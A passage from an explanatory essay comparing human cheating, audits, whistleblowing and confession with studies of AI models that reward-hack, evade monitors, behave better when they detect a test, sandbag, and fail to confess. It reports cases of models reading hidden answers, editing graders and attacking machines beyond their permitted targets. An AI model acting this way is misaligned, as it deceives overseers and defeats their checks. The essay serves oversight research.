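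In a separate set of tasks that reworded the same scenarios, models with the detailed rule broke it 1.7% of the time, while the stronger guard still allowed no violations. Even in the main experiment, zero violations in 384 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would matter to a company running millions of tasks.

Strictness also had a drawback, much as Langbein says it does for trustees. Tasks averaged 6.2 points with the detailed rule and 6.8 with the stronger guard, according to X's measure of the value of the work, which subtracts small penalties for delays. The detailed rule required models to use the internal specialist whenever one was available, so a model that followed it exactly would have accepted 2 points when it could have asked for approval and earned 9.

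A rule can also suggest behaviour that nobody had considered. In another of X's experiments, four AI agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the system cut any request above 30 to 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare, only 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the limit was secret. When the agents knew the limit, 16 were. Adding an instruction to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

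The file experiment was a mild test of temptation. The model could always get approval, and doing so earned it only one point less than breaking the rule. A coding model given an impossible task has no such alternative, and GPT-5 usually cheated on the impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues made from real software projects. The models in the file experiment were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, although three larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also committed no violations under the two best arrangements.

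On coding tasks, developers can often remove the opportunity to cheat by keeping the answer where the model cannot reach it. If METR's scoring program had stored the correct result on a separate computer, o3 could not have copied it. This prevents the cheat but does not stop models from trying, as Gui saw when models searched for solutions he had removed. Developers also have to know which opportunities exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended.

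## Audits and surprise inspections

A guard or a rule covers only the opportunities to cheat that somebody foresaw. An inspector can look for other cheating afterwards by comparing what people reported with what they did. Audits of people can deter cheating by those who expect to be inspected and detect cheating that happens anyway, but an audit of an AI system may have to rely on detection alone.

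### When cheating pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from anything else he could do with his time. Offenders need not have unusual motives, because they may simply face different costs and benefits. In the simplest version, which counts only money, cheating pays when:

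gain > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a village official can steal $1,000 from a road fund and would lose $10,000 if caught. If he has a 4% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $400, so stealing earns him $600 on average. At 10% he breaks even, and above 10% he loses money on average by stealing. The government could also deter him without paying for extra inspections, by leaving the chance at 4% and raising the penalty above $25,000. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment.

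An official who steals is penalized only if someone inspects their work, notices the theft and imposes the penalty. If auditors visit every official but notice only 30% of thefts, and a fifth of those lead to a penalty, a thief has a 6% chance of being penalized. The expected penalty is then $600, so stealing is still profitable.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically a grant of about $8,800. Before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly check their project and read the results aloud at a village meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

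To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. His team also checked local prices and wages, and compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. Some material always gets lost in construction, so they built four short test roads to find out how much.

About 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected them. The gap varied with the statistical method, and Olken put it at about eight percentage points overall.

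Nearly all of this must have been deterrence. When the engineers took their measurements, the auditors had visited only one village in each group of neighbouring villages that expected audits. The villages already audited did not do significantly better than those still waiting for an audit. Olken concluded that the threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors imposed, had reduced the theft.

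Even so, almost 20% of the money went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half had not kept their daily ledger properly, for example, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and officials rarely faced prosecution. The audits had the most effect where the village head was up for re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

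Some of the self-dealing may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In the audited villages, more of the road jobs went to relatives of the officials in charge. Olken points out that this could have an innocent explanation, since an official worried about an audit may prefer workers he trusts.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

The Indonesian audits deterred thefts that the auditors could rarely have proved. Nearly the opposite happened in Chicago schools. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt examined pupils' answers to multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had changed them or given away the correct ones.

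They combined two clues. Pupils whose teacher cheats for them should do surprisingly well that year and surprisingly badly the next, because they have not learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average improvement from 0 (the smallest in the city) to 1 (the largest) and calculated:

score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81, or 1.71. A good teacher's class that ranks 0.95, and whose pupils still make fair progress the next year and rank 0.60, scores only 1.06.

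The other clue was unusual patterns in the answers. A cheating teacher might fill in the same run of answers for half the class, and pupils might get hard questions right but easy ones wrong. Either clue can have an innocent explanation, and in most classes the two were largely unrelated. But suspicious jumps in scores became sharply more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

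Their method misses a lot of tampering. When they changed three consecutive answers on real answer sheets for a quarter of a class, it detected the change only 4% of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases.

In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). A few weeks after the original test, trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets. Reading scores in the most suspicious classes fell by 16.2 points, more than pupils normally gain in a year. In classes that had improved a lot but had ordinary-looking answers, reading scores rose slightly. The method could therefore distinguish cheating from good teaching, which an inspector could not do from the size of the improvement alone.

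Chicago had already been retesting about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action. So teachers had little to fear even if a retest exposed them. They seem to have responded to incentives, since cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes after the city attached more importance to test scores in 1996.

### Inspecting a model that has nothing to lose

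AI developers can inspect far more than the Indonesian government could, because they can record every command a model runs and have another model read all of it. But penalties don't deter a model once training is over, so developers cannot make up for rare inspections with heavier penalties. If a company reads 4% of a model's runs, it will find at most about 4% of the cheating, and the inspections will not change how the model behaves in the other 96%.

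Detection can still be useful when it doesn't deter cheating. A company that catches a model cheating can throw away the result, repair the test or stop using the model for that kind of work. How much this helps depends on how much cheating the company catches and how often it suspects honest work.

### Reading the whole record

A monitor is a person or program that reads an AI's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating in the records of 17 models on 38 research tasks. Each model had one session per task and was told to reach a passing score, but was not encouraged to cheat. An evaluator then read the full record, aided by automatic checks for whether the model had opened a file of answers, changed the grader or written an answer directly into its code.

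The evaluator found 105 cheats, including at least three by each model. The cheating rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks but 2.9% on tasks that required a specific piece of working software. On one of the open-ended tasks, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Open-ended research gives a model control over both the result and much of the evidence for it. The trader Nick Leeson had similar control because he also ran the office that recorded his trades.

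Huang and colleagues then examined 57 of these records more closely to find the first step at which the model switched from solving the task to exploiting the evaluation. They could identify that step in 51 records. Half of the time it came more than 71% of the way through the recorded steps, and in 30 of the 51 it came in the final third. Gui's coding models behaved similarly when they began with honest work and searched for the answer after getting stuck.

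An inspector who checks early in a run would usually find the model working honestly, and one who checks only the finished report could miss how the model got its result. In 27 of the 51 records, the model stopped working honestly after it came across something such as exposed answers or a lax scoring rule. A monitor that watched for access to the answers or changes to the scoring could therefore alert inspectors while the model was still working.

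### Planted tasks and known loopholes

Huang's team could count only the instances of cheating that its evaluator detected. Measuring how much an inspector misses requires knowing where the cheating is. A shopkeeper who suspects a cashier might put marked banknotes in the till, and researchers set similar traps for models.

One kind of trap is a task that nobody can pass honestly, such as the coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that Zhong and colleagues built. These traps are easy to build badly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used 696 of these altered tasks from real software projects but had to leave out 120 because the alteration had broken the test file.

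Another trap is an ordinary task with a loophole that the designer knows about. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and gave them access to files. In some games, one file contained the answer. Others had a bug in the code or a file with the opponent's private instructions. A program recorded whenever a model used one of these loopholes.

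Twelve models played 21 games, in series of three. Averaged across the types of loophole, they cheated in 17.2% of series, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model exploited one loophole was a poor guide to how often it exploited another. GLM-5.1 opened the hidden answer in 10% of series but read its opponent's instructions in 60%. An inspector who tested only one loophole could easily clear a model that would exploit another.

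In further experiments with five of the models, most cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Forbidding them to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it. Raising the stakes made surprisingly little difference. Claude and Gemini cheated less when told they would be punished or replaced if they lost. Under Becker's condition, they should have cheated more, since the threat makes winning worth more and adds no penalty for cheating. Chicago's teachers behaved much more as Becker would expect.

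Three of the models also played ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. A company that catches a model cheating in a long session should therefore check the rest of that session.

Planted loopholes remove the need for a judge only because the designers define cheating in advance. Roth's program counted any reading of the hidden answer as cheating, even if the model was just looking through the files and never used the answer. It also could not record tricks its designers had not thought of.

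### How many cheats a monitor catches

Khursheed and colleagues used planted tasks to test monitors. They mainly wanted to know whether a model that has learned to value honesty can still learn to cheat. They used character training to teach gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a set of written rules, one of which forbade gaming an evaluation. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating earned a reward.

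The character training did not prevent the model from learning to cheat. On short coding puzzles that no honest solution could pass, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38% after the reinforcement learning. Two character-trained versions, which had learned the same rules with different justifications, ended at 52% and 13%. Results varied so much between repeated training runs that the gap between these two versions may be due to chance.

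Three Claude models then acted as monitors, reading the records and rating each one from 1 to 10 for suspicion. Khursheed and colleagues set each monitor's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 2% of honest passes. On the short puzzles the monitors caught most of the cheats, though Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest monitor, did less well in one case. When it could not see the model's reasoning, it caught 86% of the cheats by the model without character training but only 61% of those by the character-trained versions. On the tasks from real software projects, all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats.

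The character-trained models had mostly cheated on different tasks from the original model, where cheating is harder to spot. On 70 software tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught the character-trained models about as often as the original, so character training probably had not taught them to hide their cheating. A catch rate therefore depends on the tasks as well as the monitor, and a company cannot assume that a rate from someone else's test will apply to its own work.

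Giving the monitors the model's reasoning as well did not always help. It made no difference for the two larger monitors. Haiku did better with it on the short puzzles but worse on the software tasks.

### False alarms

A false-positive rate of 2% sounds low, but honest runs usually far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 5% involve cheating, and uses a monitor that catches 61% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. It finds 305 of the 500 cheats. It also flags 190 of the 9,500 honest runs, so about four in ten of its accusations are false. The general formula is:

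share of flags that are right = c × d / (c × d + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of runs that involve cheating, d is the share of cheats the monitor catches, and f is the false-positive rate. The table shows the same monitor on 10,000 runs with different amounts of cheating.

| Runs that involve cheating | Cheats found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,220 | 160 | 88% |
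| 5% | 305 | 190 | 62% |
| 2% | 122 | 196 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 200 | 3% |

As cheating becomes rarer, a flag from the same monitor is less likely to be correct. A monitor that works well on tasks designed to tempt a model could therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. The 2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. For the short puzzles, Khursheed's team set it using 187 honest passes, so it is based on about four mistaken flags. If the true rate were 4%, the company with 5% cheating would get 380 false alarms, more than the number of cheats it found.

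A monitor with many false alarms can still save an inspector a lot of work. In the example with 5% cheating, it flags 495 runs, and 305 of them are cheats. If the company's staff read 495 runs at random instead, they would find about 25 cheats. But 190 of the flagged runs are false alarms, so it would be a mistake to treat a flag as proof of cheating.

Chicago retested the suspicious classes before it opened any investigation. A developer can similarly rerun a flagged task with the answers out of reach. This is easier than retesting children, because a model can repeat the task many times without remembering the first attempt. If the model keeps failing, it probably did not earn its original pass. If it succeeds, it could have done the work honestly the first time, but it may have cheated anyway.

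### Reading a model's internal activity

An inspector can read an employee's emails but not his thoughts, and a lie detector measures only his pulse, breathing and sweat. But a developer can record the numbers a language model computes while it writes and search them for signs of cheating.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried this on three small models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of gaming an evaluation. They then used a program to separate each copy's internal activity into simpler patterns, and trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by those patterns. For each word or part of a word in an answer, the classifier estimates the probability that the model is cheating. The monitor flags the answer if these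 estimates average at least 0.5.

They tested the monitor on these copies and on others that it had not seen before, for which between 5% and 90% of the training examples involved gaming. GPT-4o judged which answers really did game the task. The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × caught × right / (caught + right)

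A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and whose flags are correct 90% of the time has an F1 score of 0.85. Wilhelm and colleagues got F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.96 on the copies trained with at least some examples of gaming.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the signs of cheating in Llama were strongest near the start and then faded, while in Qwen they grew towards the end. A monitor that checked only the opening would work on Llama but fail on Qwen. With a model like Llama, it might be able to stop a dishonest answer before the user saw any of it.

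These results are far from showing that the classifier can catch a large model cheating on real work. The classifier learned to tell a copy trained on gaming from one that was not, so it may partly detect the training rather than the cheating. The evidence would be more convincing if the classifier could separate a single model's honest answers from its dishonest ones. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and a company cannot use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect where cheating is rare.

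### When the test looks like a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory tests measured the cars' exhaust accurately, but only under conditions the software could detect. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

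Olken avoided this problem in Indonesia by telling the villages about the audits but not about the engineers who would dig up the roads. If officials had known about the engineers, they might have built a better road without stealing any less elsewhere.

Traps for AI have the same weakness as the emissions test, in that they can be recognized as tests. A coding task whose tests contradict its instructions looks odd, and so does a word game with the answer in a nearby file. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it was told in a line of text that it was in a benchmark. Volkswagen planned its cheating, but a model can learn in training to behave differently when there are signs of a check, without anyone intending it.

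Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs when it recognises a test and in 30% of all other runs. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 17.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 7.5%. The later version will appear much more honest, although it still cheats in 30% of its real work.

Recent models often notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are also becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read.

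Reading the records of a model's everyday work is the closest thing to driving the car on an ordinary road. If the model mistakes real work for a test and behaves well, that does no harm. But everyday work contains no planted cheats, so the company can count the cheats its monitor found but cannot directly count the ones it missed.

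## Disclosure, confession and tip-offs

A monitor can miss a cheat that the model could describe, since the model has access to the whole task and sometimes reasons openly about breaking the rules. People also rely on insiders to uncover human misconduct. They require advisers to declare their interests, reward employees who report fraud and forgive the first cartel member to confess. OpenAI has tried something similar by training a model to report honestly on its own answers.

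### Advisers who come clean

A client who knows that her adviser earns a commission can discount his advice. Trust law relies on this when it lets a principal consent to a disclosed conflict of interest. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave the client worse off.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

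In one group, advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those two, a note in large bold type disclosed this incentive to the estimator. Every adviser also gave a private best estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The table shows averages per jar.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
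|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators seem to have become a little more sceptical, but not enough, and their guesses still rose by $1.33. They earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, while their advisers earned more, though both differences in pay fell just short of statistical significance.

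The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to underestimate them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when estimators did not know about the conflict and $255,394 when they did. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that estimators again earned less with disclosure.

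Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. Later experiments gave mixed support to the first explanation, since some advisers became more restrained after disclosure. They gave strong support to the second, since participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

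Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In another experiment, people chose between two die rolls for prizes, and one roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers got a prize roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers complied if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% complied if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers who were told by the adviser trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it. The pressure eased when choosers learned of the conflict secretly from someone else or could decide in private.

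Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, whereas real advisers are often unintentionally biased.

### Employees who report fraud

An employee may come across fraud during ordinary work, while an outsider has to search for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They searched roughly 800 news articles for each case.

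Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. The media and regulators outside finance exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, only 7%.

Employees often suffered badly for speaking up. In 82% of the cases where a whistleblower gave a name, that person claimed the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many said they would not speak up again.

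Money seems to overcome some of this reluctance. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected an average of $46.7 million. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for several of the differences between industries. They found no evidence that the protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

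### Cartels and the race to confess

Leniency programmes rely mainly on companies' fear that another member of their cartel will report it first. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to keep prices high, and often nobody else has proof. Under the US Department of Justice's programme, which began in 1978 and became much more generous in 1993, the first company to report a cartel and cooperate can avoid criminal prosecution. Companies that come forward later can usually hope only for a lighter penalty. After the 1993 reform, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, and the European Union and many other governments now run similar programmes. Their effect on the number of cartels is hard to measure because nobody can count those that stay secret.

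Suppose two companies can each make another $20 million by continuing to fix prices. If neither confesses, each has a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, so silence is worth $15 million on average. If one confesses first, the other pays the full $50 million. Let q be the chance that the other company is about to confess. Silence then pays only if:

15 × (1 − q) − 50 × q > 0

This holds only when q is below about 23%. Above that, a company does better by confessing at once, which gives up the future profits but avoids the fine. Each company also knows the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more nervous.

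Such a race would not help much with copies of one AI model, which would probably all confess or all stay silent.

### How confession training works

A developer can make a model's honest reports more common by rewarding them in training, though it cannot use a payment such as $46.7 million as an incentive. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

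The model first answers a user's request, and graders score the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A new message then asks the model for a report on that answer. The report must list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assess whether it met each one, and mention any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated successfully and then admits it is rewarded for both the answer and the report.

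In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. They note that the model, unlike a person using a real tip line, also keeps what it gained from the misconduct.

Barak and colleagues explain the incentives with a hard programming problem. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then earns five times as much reward on average as an honest attempt. Even if falsely denying the cheating would also fool the honesty grader half of the time, the model does better to confess if the grader accepts true confessions more often than that. They expect the grader will usually accept a true confession, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer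 for every possible fault.

Keeping the honesty reward separate from the task reward matters because it can make confessing more rewarding than lying. Suppose each is worth one point, the model has already earned the task point by cheating, and the honesty grader accepts 90% of true confessions and 50% of lies. The model would average 1.9 points by confessing and 1.5 by lying. If a confession cancelled the task point, the average for confessing would fall to 0.9, while the average for lying would stay at 1.5.

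If the model keeps the first point, it gains as much from cheating as it did before. English courts, by contrast, took the profit away from trustees. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. A developer could still use them to find and repair a faulty test, so that the next model has less to gain from cheating.

### The word-count experiment

A model that has learned to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its reports. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak model to grade both.

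In one task, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef who tries a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length, and the grader often treated the labels as correct. As training went on, the grader got worse at detecting when the model had broken the rule.

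The reports, by contrast, became more honest during training. In its report on the chef's letter, the model wrote that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the required counts. By the end of training, it reported nearly all of its failures on these tasks, even though the honesty grader was no better at counting than the other grader.

This is good evidence for Barak and colleagues' argument, but a wrong word count is easy to confess. The rule is precise, and even a weak grader can follow the explanation once the model points to the sentence. Misconduct that takes a page to explain would be a harder test.

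Across OpenAI's wider set of tests, which it designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average. Judging by OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all answers, not only of those that broke instructions. If so, a model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers would fail to admit more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says nearly all the cases the model failed to admit involved unclear instructions or mistakes it had not noticed.

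Barak and colleagues also compared reports from before and after a newer round of training. The reports changed little when the answer was good. When the answer was bad, the model more often admitted that it had failed a particular goal and less often said that it was unsure. Reports got worse in one test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, which warned the model that it would not be released if it scored above 50%. After training, the model usually admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but it often left out that it had done so to stay under the limit, a motive an investigator would want to know at least as much as the act.

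### Models that see nothing wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published much less encouraging results from models that it had simply questioned. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. The rules allow the model to hack only certain targets. Another AI model read the records and flagged attempts to break the rules.

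The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models attempted to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the machine they were running on. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

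When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

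These findings are compatible with OpenAI's because the two tests differed. OpenAI had trained its model to write reports and made it check its answer against each instruction in turn. AISI does not mention any such training for the models it questioned, and it asked them a more general question. The kind of misconduct probably matters too. A model that labels a sentence "(12)" without counting the words has the evidence available to it, but a model that thinks it is allowed to attack a neighbouring machine believes it has nothing to confess.

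Suppose a trained model reports 95% of the cheating it recognises as cheating and 30% of the rest. It will report about 89% of its cheating on a test where it recognises 90% of it, but only about 50% on a test where it recognises 30%. Researchers using the first test would therefore judge the model more honest than researchers using the second.

Asking models what they did, rather than whether they did wrong, might help. On a customs form, travellers declare whether they are carrying meat, not whether they are smuggling. A developer could likewise ask a model which machines it connected to and which files it opened, then decide whether it broke the rules. This would catch cases where a model admits an action but calls it acceptable. But the developer would have to know what to ask, and could often find the answer in the model's command log instead.

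### Practising on small mistakes

Models can also learn to confess from examples, without any reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects such as biology. The model gave a false answer in half of them. In every conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret purpose. In one, it worked as a tutor while trying to get the user to open a suspicious link. In another, it booked travel for visitors but chose only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. The researchers instructed it to keep the purpose confidential, and afterwards asked whether it had a secret purpose.

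The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret purpose. The trained version nearly always admitted having one, and almost never claimed one when it had none. Training raised the F1 score from 0 to 0.98. When the researchers asked what the purpose was, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

Training a model to admit mistakes about biology surprisingly carries over to admitting a secret plan, and another experiment in the study helps explain what the model learned. Li and colleagues picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, so that it presumably believed its wrong answers. Most of the benefit for admitting secret purposes disappeared when they trained it to call these answers false, which was correct. Much of the benefit returned when they instead trained it to call the answers true, in line with its apparent belief. The training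 seems to teach a model to say what it believes, which would help with a secret the model knows it is keeping, but not with an attack on a machine if the model thinks the rules allow the attack.

The trained model pursued its secret purposes as successfully as before, so there was no sign that confessing had reformed it or led to the moral licensing that Cain found in advisers. However, when a user contradicted the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its confessions may therefore reflect disobedience, since confessing meant ignoring an order. Li and colleagues also planted every secret purpose in the instructions, and a model might find it harder to describe a purpose it had picked up during training.

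### Gaming the honesty grader

OpenAI's method uses a reward, so it has the usual weakness that a model learns whatever the grader scores highly. Random errors by the grader may do little harm, because they favour no particular kind of report. Consistent errors are more dangerous because, if a grader tends to accept a certain kind of excuse, training will make that excuse more common.

Barak and colleagues' argument depends on the grader accepting true confessions more readily than false denials. This could fail for subtle misconduct. Suppose a grader notices hidden tampering only 1% of the time, but misunderstands a true but complicated confession 10% of the time and marks it as inaccurate. Saying nothing then earns the reward 99% of the time and confessing earns it 90% of the time, so training favours silence. A developer could correct this by penalising omissions, but in this example the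 penalty would have to be more than nine times the reward, and the grader would still have to catch some of the tampering.

A model may also learn to sound honest. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that began nearly all of its answers with "Unfortunately" and then a phrase such as "I must disclose". Many of the answers were truthful, but the opening apparently earned a high reward whatever came after it. Larger models in the study developed milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly".

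A confession can be a kind of flattery. If a grader rewards contrition, a model may learn to admit faults it does not have, much as it might praise a user's bad poem. OpenAI's model showed little sign of this, since it mostly reported no faults when its answers were good.

A model that has learned to aim for whatever its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 seems to have done, would confess because the honesty grader rewards confessions. Its reports might become less honest if it inferred that they were no longer graded, or that the grader now rewarded a clean record.

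### Flattery the model does not notice

Sycophancy is probably harder for a model to confess than cheating on a test. Returning a stored answer is a definite act that the model can describe, but when it praises a poem because the user wrote it, it may have nothing to report except the praise.

Models tend not to predict their own sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models gave up correct answers in a range of academic subjects when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. Nearly all of the predictions were flat denials. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted a rate of 0% in every subject.

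Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how they would act across nine kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy and reward hacking. The correlation between these predictions and what the models did was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. The models seem to have had a rough theory of how AI systems behave and no special knowledge of themselves. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The newest models in the study did no better.

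These were forecasts, and a confession should be easier because the model can reread what it did. If it switched from a right answer to a wrong one after an objection, the conversation shows the switch. Requiring the model to check each change of answer against the evidence in its report might catch many such cases.

Rereading is less useful when the user states an opinion at the start and the model agrees. To recognise the agreement as sycophancy, the model would have to know what it would have said if the user had held the opposite view. Christian and Mazor found that models were poor at estimating what they would have decided if they had not been given a piece of information. Barak and colleagues found a related problem when they tested whether confessions helped a monitor detect that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitor that read confessions did worse than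 one that read the model's chain of thought.

People have the same problem. Cain's advisers had good reason to keep their private estimates accurate, yet those who gained from high guesses gave slightly higher private estimates too. The difference could be due to chance, but Cain suggests that they may have partly persuaded themselves that the higher figures were right. A sincere flatterer like Mardonius would not have confessed even if he had been promised forgiveness.

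A developer does not have to rely on a model's self-knowledge, though. Running Plutarch's test on fresh copies of the model can expose flattery that it would sincerely deny.

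## What punishment does to people and to models

When a developer catches a model flattering users or cheating on tests, the obvious next step is to penalise that behaviour in further training. This works differently from a punishment such as a fine, which gives an offender a reason to behave but otherwise leaves him the same person. A training penalty changes the numbers inside the model, so training produces a somewhat different model.

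### Deterrence and selection

The Indonesian officials in Olken's study stole less because they expected an audit. Under Becker's condition, a large enough expected penalty can deter officials from a theft they have never tried. This kind of deterrence requires someone who can foresee the penalty and will still be around to suffer it.

Training works by selection instead. The model does not need to foresee a penalty, but it has to misbehave before the penalty can affect it. In the toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait could not spread or decline if none of the available actions displayed it. Similarly, a penalty for attacking other computers has no direct effect on a model that never attacks one during training, although penalties for other misconduct might have a more general effect.

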